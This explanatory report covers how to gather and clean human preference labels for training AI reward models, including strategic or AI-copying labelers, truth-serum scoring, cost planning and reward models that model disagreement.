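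Labelers can also exaggerate. If five people rate a response 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.4. The last labeler can raise it to 2.6 by answering 5. The median stays at 2 whatever she answers, so a developer who uses medians removes her reason to exaggerate. But the median also ignores how strongly people feel, and a minority with a different view may not affect it at all.

A method's rules can create new opportunities for strategic answers. In the Warsaw study of choice matching, the donation to reforestation depended on how much people who named similar prices for solar panels chose to give. Lehmann points out that someone who wanted to maximize donations could name a low price to join the less generous group, then give a lot to raise its average. The review doesn't say that anyone did this.

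Higher pay helps in theory. Lehmann reports that when Baillon, Peker and van der Zee allow for outside motives in their analysis of peer betting, they find that larger rewards always make people more truthful. They also find that outside motives reduce effort. But a developer rarely knows how strong a labeler's outside motives are, so they can't tell how much pay would be enough.

Labelers who answer strategically to influence the model are hard to recognize because their answers look like those of a small group with strong values. A developer could tell a random half of labelers, truthfully, that their answers on some items won't be used for training. If the two halves answer those items differently, some labelers are probably answering strategically. Running this test means the developer can't train on half of the labels for those items.

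### False beliefs that look like values

People who want the same thing can disagree because they believe different things. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a disagreement in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They asked people to help train a simulated self-driving car by choosing between two driving videos at a time. Both cars obeyed the law, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before starting, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

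Each group had 46 people after attention checks. People who had seen the video of the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. The difference was small but statistically significant, though neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain labelers.

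The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar values. A developer who saw only the labels could still conclude that some people value speed and others safety. That developer would probably keep the mistaken labels and might build a separate model for the people who gave them.

Such beliefs can affect the trained model. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent had perfect control and the simulated labelers knew this, it earned 7.9 points on average. When they thought half its moves would be random, it earned 3.5.

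As in the foreign aid example, the developer can give labelers the facts and ask again. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about the model's known limits, or showing them its current behavior between rounds of training. But labelers may not understand technical information, and each update takes time. The choice of examples also matters, since a single video shifted preferences in the experiment.

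### Different readings of the same word

Labelers can interpret an instruction differently and still be consistent in their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Repeating an item doesn't reveal the difference, because each labeler gives the same answer again. Asking labelers to predict others' answers doesn't reveal it either, because those who assume that everyone reads the word as they do will expect others to agree with them.

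Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and asks what to do with its leftover medicine. Response A explains how to dispose of the medicine, while Response B offers more sympathy and fewer details. The developer can ask labelers which response is more informative, which is more comforting and which is more helpful. If labelers agree on the first two questions but split on the third, they see the same qualities in the responses but differ either in what they think "helpful" means or in what they value.

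The developer can then define "helpful" in the instructions and ask again. If the split disappears, the instructions were probably unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should fix the question when the instructions are unclear, while differences in values may justify personalizing the model. But labelers can follow the new definition without changing their minds about what users need, so the split can disappear even if their values differ.

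Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest a statistical check from educational testing called differential item functioning. It compares people from different groups who answer alike overall and looks for items on which the groups still differ. It can find suspicious items, but the developer has to interview labelers to learn how they read those items. Both cost more than repeating a question.

### Too few labelers per item

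Suppose 10% of people choose B and labelers predict this correctly. If one of four labelers chooses B, B's share is 25%, so under the original truth serum her answer scores ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.92. She would get the same score if she had chosen B by mistake, so a mistake looks like a surprisingly common opinion.

Rules that pay labelers for matching each other err in the other direction. A labeler in this group who prefers B has a 73% chance of being the only one of the four who does. When that happens, she matches nobody and looks careless on that item, even if she read it more closely than the others did.

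The original rule needs a large group. Lehmann's example is a prediction that 1 in 16 people will give a particular answer, which takes at least 16 answers to check. Telling whether 10% or 20% of people choose B, with a 5% chance of error each way, takes about 133 answers. MultiPref contains about 42,000 labels on 10,461 pairs. With 133 labelers per pair, the same number of labels would cover about 315 pairs.

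The small-group versions of the truth serum solve the problem of how to pay labelers, but they don't show whether the single vote for B on a particular item is a mistake. The developer can test how fragile a result is by removing one labeler at random and repeating the calculation. With four labelers, the result will often change.

### Labelers who consult the same AI model

Labelers who copy their answers from the same AI model agree with one another without having formed an opinion. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two such labelers score 0.50 per item on balanced items if the model always gives them the same answers, while two careful labelers who are each right 90% of the time score 0.32. A careful person who disagrees with the model then looks unreliable, so the developer discards the person's dissenting labels and keeps the model's mistakes.

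Even a single labeler who copies an AI model's answers is hard to spot. *TaP* (2025) compared judgments of 300 pairs of responses. AI labelers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and human labelers nearly 80%. Humans agreed with AI models about as often as with one another, and sometimes more often, so a copier would match human partners about as often as an honest labeler would.

Estimates of how many people use AI for online surveys vary widely:

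- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.
- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had apparently not composed themselves.
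- Stanford GSB, the university's business school, describes a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work.
- Researchers affiliated with Prolific reported in April 2026 that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms were likely non-human, with MTurk again the exception, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026).

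The figures differ partly because the last study looked for surveys that a chatbot had completed, while the others included people who used AI for help. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings.

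The first three studies cover written answers, so they don't show how often people use AI to choose between two responses. Checking for pasted text doesn't work when labelers only click on a choice. Known-answer questions may not catch AI use either, because the suspected AI users in the keystroke study outperformed other participants.

Developers can cause the same problem by showing labelers an AI model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people mark the themes in quotes from community discussions. Without suggestions, all five labelers of a quote agreed with GPT-4 on only 8% of the themes it had picked. That rose to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. One theme, about basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19 when labelers saw suggestions as text.

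The suggestions made GPT-4 look better, raising its average accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't make people work faster or fail more comprehension checks, so neither measure would have warned a developer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with favorable views of AI corrected fewer of its errors, even on a task with right answers.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy based on correlated agreement. The developer has an AI model label the items, groups them by the model's answer, and applies the usual bonus and penalty within each group. Two labelers who copy the model both choose A on every item in the group where the model chose A. They match as often on different items as on the same one, so the penalty cancels the bonus and they earn nothing.

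Careful labelers still earn something for what they know beyond the model's answer. Suppose they are right 90% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On items where the model chose A, each careful labeler chooses A 74% of the time. Two careful labelers' answers match 82% of the time when they label the same item and 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²) when they label different items, so they earn the difference, 0.20.

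Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on preference data by replacing some real labelers in MultiPref with simulated cheats (copiers, random clickers and labelers who mostly followed the majority). The method scored a randomly chosen genuine labeler above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four other measures. In the worst tenth of trials, the other four ranked cheats above genuine labelers more often than not.

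The remedy works best when the developer uses the same AI model as the copiers, which is hard to arrange when labelers can choose from many models. In most cases, the developer also had to label about half of the items for the remedy to outperform ordinary correlated agreement. The guarantee covers labelers who copy or click at random on some items, but not those who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's. A labeler who sincerely agrees with the model on every item earns nothing, just like a copier.

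Asking people not to use AI may be a simpler first step. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered answer quality. Both results predate widespread use of AI agents that can operate a web browser. When Xu and Malkin tested such agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete the survey.

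### Asking for predictions may change the answers

A labeler who has just estimated that 80% of people will choose A may hesitate to choose B, because she doubts her own judgment or doesn't want to seem odd. If she chooses A instead, her disagreement is already missing from the data when the developer calculates scores.

The order of the questions matters. In the study of Stanford students by Ross, Greene and House, people predicted others' choices before stating their own. Some may have adjusted their choices to fit their predictions, which would make the two look more closely related than they are. This would also raise the f-variety, so a group that only followed its members' guesses about the majority could seem to have real opinions.

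In Weaver and Prelec's donation experiment, people exaggerated less about donating when they predicted others' answers and were also told that the scoring would reward honesty. Either change could have been the cause, so the effect of making predictions is difficult to isolate. That effect may also be small when labelers already think about one another because their pay depends on it.

Michael and colleagues asked for predictions at the end of each section of their survey, after people had given their own opinions on its topic. Developers can do the same and stop labelers from changing earlier answers. This doesn't fully protect later batches, because labelers then know the question is coming. Asking separate people for predictions would avoid the problem, but the f-variety needs both a choice and a prediction from each person.

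A developer can measure the effect by asking only a random half of labelers for predictions and comparing the two halves' answers. If the question lowered B's share from 30% to 27%, meaning that one dissenter in ten had switched, the developer would need about 3,500 independent answers from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### Who bears the cost

Users get worse answers when a method keeps labelers' mistakes, but when it discards genuine disagreement, the first people harmed are the labelers who disagreed. Labelers whose values few others share already tend to get low agreement scores, and a developer who takes those scores as a sign of carelessness may reject their work.

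On crowd-work sites, a few rejections can reduce a labeler's later income. Xu and Malkin, for example, accepted only people with approval rates over 98%, so a labeler who has completed 200 tasks no longer qualifies if four of them were rejected. If other developers use the same cutoff, they will also lose her views, even if they never score labelers by how often they agree with others.

Exclusion rules can affect people other than dissenters. According to research described by the survey organization NORC, strict rules can remove genuine respondents who are prone to lapses of attention, which may bias the results.

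Users who share the missing views get a model that fits them less well, and they are unlikely to find out why. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whose labels a filter removed.

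## Planning a collection and using the labels

A developer can run cheap checks on every item but expensive ones on only a few. The example plan below starts with 1,000 pairs of responses, and its labelers and their answers are invented.

### The first 5,750 labels

Five labelers judge each pair. The developer adds repeated pairs and questions with known answers, then asks a much larger group to judge 20 of the pairs that most divided the labelers.

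| Part | Calculation | Answers | Cost at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1,000 pairs × 5 labelers | 5,000 | $2,500 |
| Repeats | 10% of 5,000 | 500 | $250 |
| Known-answer questions | 5% of 5,000 | 250 | $125 |
| Second stage | 20 items × 300 people | 6,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | | 11,750 | $5,875 |

Ghafouri and colleagues give this price in a cost example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In the second stage, each answer consists of a labeler's choice and their prediction of how others will choose.

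In a collection with 25 labelers, each labeler judges 200 ordinary pairs, 20 repeats and 10 known-answer questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They suggest repeating only 5–8% of items, but 5% of 200 is 10 repeats, so a small collection needs a higher rate. The form lets labelers rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "about the same" or "can't judge".

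Someone who picks A or B at random changes about 10 of the 20 repeated answers. If careful labelers change 10% of theirs, flagging everyone who changes at least six catches 98% of random clickers but also about 1% of careful labelers. Flagging everyone who misses at least three known-answer questions catches 95% of random clickers but also about 1% of labelers who are right 95% of the time.

Real labels can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). If careful labelers change 32% of their answers, the cutoff of six changes flags about two thirds of those labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting the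 cutoff from repeats of items where one response is obviously better, and reviewing a flagged labeler's answers before excluding anyone.

The 500 repeats also help estimate how much of the disagreement across the whole pool comes from stable differences between people. Suppose two different labelers disagree on 30% of items and a single labeler contradicts herself on 12%. By the formula that Saravanan and colleagues proved, stable differences account for the other 18 points, or about three fifths of the disagreement.

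### Choosing 20 items for a closer look

Asking 300 people about all 1,000 pairs would take 300,000 answers and cost $150,000. A much smaller group would be too few, because hundreds of answers per item are needed to use the f-variety, which measures how closely predictions follow choices. If predictions vary as they did in the Stanford speeding-fine story, 300 answers are enough to separate a sincerely divided group from random clickers with a cutoff of 0.11, with about a 1% chance of mistaking either for the other. But if the two sides' average predictions differ by only 10 points instead of 20, the developer will mistake most sincerely divided groups for random clickers.

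The first votes are a poor guide to which items deserve this attention. Suppose 900 of the pairs have a clearly better response, the other 100 are contested, with people divided 60 to 40, and labelers make mistakes on 10% of answers. About 132 pairs will split 3–2, and only 59 of those will be contested. The developer can narrow the list by showing each of these pairs again to the two people who were outvoted, which takes 264 more labels and costs $132. Both will repeat their original votes on about 46 pairs, of which 39 are contested.

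The developer then chooses 20 pairs that represent different kinds of disagreement, such as length, refusals or political content. A decision about one pair is more useful if it also applies to dozens of others. A few of the 20 should be pairs that split 4–1 where the lone dissenter strongly preferred her choice and stood by it. When people divide 80 to 20 on a pair, five labelers split 3–2 only 26% of the time, so a list of 3–2 splits underrepresents pairs on which a small minority disagrees.

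All 300 people should answer all 20 items, so that the developer can also look for value groups.

### What each result leads to

The developer should go through the results in the order below, because misread instructions and false beliefs can also raise the f-variety.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on which response is more informative and which is kinder, but split on which is more helpful | The instructions leave "helpful" open | Correct the instructions and relabel similar items |
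| People who choose B are more likely to be wrong about a relevant fact | The item mixes fact and value | Split the question: settle the fact, then ask for the preference again |
| Many people choose "can't judge", and the two sides make the same predictions | Few people have an opinion | Drop the label |
| Few people choose "can't judge", but the two sides make the same predictions | Random clicking, mild preferences, or no idea what others think | Ask the same people again a few days later |
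| The 300 people divide 90 to 10 | The 3–2 split was mostly slips or chance | Ask the first-stage minority again and replace any labels they withdraw |
| People still divide after learning the facts and reading clear instructions, and stand by their answers | Different tastes or values | Keep both views |

The first two rows need more than a choice and a prediction. A box for reasons will usually suggest which follow-up question to ask.

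Suppose 165 of the 300 people choose response A about the vegan teenager and 135 choose B, with an f-variety of 0.18. Taken alone, these figures look like a difference in values. The developer asks everyone whether unfortified vegetables supply enough vitamin B12. Eight people who chose A and 47 who chose B answer yes, which is wrong. After everyone learns the correct answer, 38 of those 47 switch to A and nobody else changes. The developer replaces those 38 labels and keeps the other 97 votes for B, so the item goes into training as 68% to 32% rather than 55% to 45%.

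For divided items outside the second stage, the developer can apply what they learned from the 20 items about the same kind of disagreement. If two pairs about refusals depended on an unclear rule, the other pairs about refusals probably need relabeling too. If nothing learned from the 20 items applies, recording the vote as 3–2 is safer than guessing which labels are mistakes.

### What to tell labelers about pay

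A labeler who completes all 230 first-stage questions costs $115. The developer could pay $105 of this for finishing and $1 for each correct answer to a known-answer question, and explain it as follows:

"You will earn $105 for completing this batch, plus $1 for each of 10 check questions you answer correctly. Some questions will appear twice. You can choose 'about the same' or 'can't judge' whenever that is your honest answer. You will never lose pay for disagreeing with other people."

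Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers not to penalize labelers for saying they are unsure, and to consider paying them in a way that doesn't penalize careful thought. A fixed payment per batch still rewards speed, so the developer should set a realistic time for each batch and review unusually fast work.

In the second stage, each person receives a flat $10. Scores from contested items shouldn't affect pay, because they depend on a labeler's views as well as her care. Suppose a labeler is in a 30% minority on all 20 items, and people predict that the minority will be 40%. Her information scores under the Bayesian truth serum total −5.8, while those of an equally careful labeler in the majority total +3.1. If the scores determined pay, she would soon learn that her views cost her money. Paying for accurate predictions would often penalize the minority too.

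### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model gives a deeply divided pair and a pair that nobody cares about the same small gap. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model that outputs an average reward μ and a spread σ for each response. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve with

average = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

where ρ allows for people judging similar responses alike and rises with the share of ties. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training brings the predicted shares of these answers as close as possible to the labelers' actual shares.

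The same average lead for A can reflect mild agreement or real division among labelers. If the average difference is 0.5 in favor of A and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 48% ties, 48% slight preferences for A and almost no strong preferences for B. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the model predicts 25% ties and 9% strong preferences for B.

To test this, the researchers measured how often a model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which labelers agree. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5, and the new model scored about 0.6. A score of 0.6 is too low to decide how to handle any one pair, but the model could help a developer choose items for the second stage. A related model picked out the 50 most divisive prompts in an existing test for chatbots. For 21 of them, one response complied and another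 refused, and eight of the prompts were unclear.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a flaw in learning a spread from choices alone. If rewards are independent and follow bell curves, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where r is a response's average reward, s its spread, and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve below x. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices can't fix the scale of either.

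The remedy is to label each response for whether its reward passes a low bar and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and +1, and a response's reward, which follows a bell curve, passes the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time. Its average is 1, because it passes the high bar half the time. Its standard deviation is 2, because 84% of a bell curve lies above one standard deviation below the average, which here is the low bar at −1. Training combines an error term for the vote shares with a weighted error term for these two labels, which the researchers call anchors.

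The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for all four datasets. However, the anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from AI judges, and the ordinary models in the comparison didn't receive them, so some of the gain may come from the extra supervision rather than from modeling the spread. On a second test, which uses real people's preferences, one version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, while an ordinary reward model scored 59.3%. In the plan above, labelers could supply the anchors themselves by saying whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

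A developer can also use the spread to choose safer responses. Fang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the spread from the average reward and found that the responses chosen this way scored higher on another reward model. However, this method can also remove responses that a minority likes. Suppose response A has an average reward of 1 and a spread of 2, while response B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Subtracting 0.67 times the spread gives A a score of −0.34 and B a score of 0.17, so the developer would choose B because people disagree less about it.

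Neither method shows why people disagree. Random slips widen the predicted spread just as different values do.

### Weighting labels by reliability

Other methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has one correct preference and that each labeler reports it with probability η, her reliability. If the model being trained currently gives her choice a probability p, the chance that her label is correct is

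w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then gives weight w to her choice and 1 − w to the other response. Her reliability becomes the average of w over all her labels, and the two calculations repeat as training continues. With a reliability of 0.9, a choice to which the model assigns a probability of 80% gets a weight of 0.97, and one to which it assigns 5% gets 0.32. In the second case, training pushes the model mostly toward the response she rejected.

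This treatment is appropriate for misclicks, but it also affects labelers who consistently hold a minority view. Suppose a labeler makes no mistakes, but her values differ from most people's on half the items. The model gives her choices a probability of 0.2 on those items and 0.9 on the rest. If those probabilities stay fixed, her estimated reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.84 after one update and settles at about 0.60. Each of her dissenting votes then counts as 28% of a vote for her choice and 72% for the other response.

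Cao and colleagues applied the method to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and to three similar methods. They measured results with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with reference answers, with an optional correction for length. On data that doesn't identify labelers, the method beat the standard versions in all eight comparisons, but label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, beat it in two of them. The largest gain, 7 points for DPO, depended on assuming an initial reliability of 0.9, and it fell to under 3 points with 0.75 or 0.99.

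*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a full table of error rates for each labeler, as Dawid and Skene did, with a tie as a third answer. The method leaves out pairs whose estimated true label is a tie and gives the others more weight when reliable labelers agree. A 3–2 vote between equally reliable labelers gets a weight of about 0.51, and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. On MultiPref, the method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so much of its effect may come from discarding pairs on which people disagree.

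### Margins that follow the vote

The last approach changes how far apart the reward model has to push two scores. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use the training loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and the margin m = |k − n/2| / (n/2) if k of n judges prefer the first response. A 5–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 4–1 vote gives 0.6 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.2. At a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.69 for a unanimous pair and 0.37 for a 3–2 pair, so training continues to pull the unanimous pair apart more strongly.

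The researchers had no additional human votes, so they sampled 10 judgments per pair from a language model. The margin measures how much the model's judgments vary, which may differ from how much people disagree. For the test, three people estimated how many people out of 10 would prefer each response in each of 150 pairs. A developer with five human votes per pair could calculate the margin from those instead.

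The table gives a main result for each method. The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

| Method | Preference data | Measured gain | Mistake or dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: average and spread | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Ranking divided pairs above agreed ones: 0.46 to 0.62 and 0.48 to 0.58; no real change in accuracy | Records only spread |
| Fang and colleagues: spread with two anchors | MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM | RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref: 72% to 78–82% | Records only spread |
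| Cao and colleagues: reliability weights | Two datasets without labeler identities, and MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 win rate with MultiPref and Llama 3: 36.7% to 41.1% | Tries to find mistakes, but treats steady dissent as error |
| Huang and colleagues: reliability and agreement weights | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | The same measure with MultiPref and Llama 3: 35.6% to 38.3% | Tries to find mistakes, but treats steady dissent as error |
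| Padmakumar and colleagues: margin | Four existing datasets with AI judgments added | Correlation with estimated preferences on prompts with several good answers: 0.57 to 0.63 | Records only uncertainty |

None of these methods can replace the decisions made after the second stage. If the developer has corrected the mistakes, a spread or a margin will mostly reflect real disagreement. Reliability weights are safest when the developer estimates them from repeats and known-answer questions and leaves out contested items.

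### Whether filtering improves the trained model

Ghafouri and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knew whether filtering or weighting labels by such checks improves a reward model. Later work by Huang and colleagues is related but doesn't answer the question. When they removed the MultiPref pairs about which labelers felt least confident, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 36.1%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%. Their own method did better on both measures, but it infers reliability from agreement with other labelers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so they used each label's position in the data as a stand-in for the labeler.

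*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behavior. It also trained only on "much better" choices, because people who judged the same pair again repeated 74% of those choices and 59% of "slightly better" ones. That gap is based on 75 repeat judgments, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on the judgments it left out.

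The evidence for rechecking labels is better than the evidence for filtering labelers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests and added preference pairs that people had rechecked in three ways.

| How people rechecked the labels | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
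| Also saw notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also used search engines, AI assistants and other tools under a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain is smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the three subsets before rechecking. Reading a pair again without help may therefore achieve little, while looking up the facts can help a lot. Reversing the labels that reviewers judged wrong also improved the model, so at least some of those labels were probably mistakes. But the procedure gives each pair a single answer, so it could also overrule a minority on contested items.

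To test the filter directly, a developer would train one reward model on all the labels, a second without the labelers who failed the repeats and known-answer questions, and a third without the same number of labelers chosen at random. Comparing the third with the first shows how much of any change comes from having less data. If two of the models choose differently on a tenth of the test pairs, the developer needs about 2,000 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. The developer should also report results separately for people on each side of the contested items, since a filter that removes dissenters can raise overall accuracy while making the model worse for users who share the dissenters' views.
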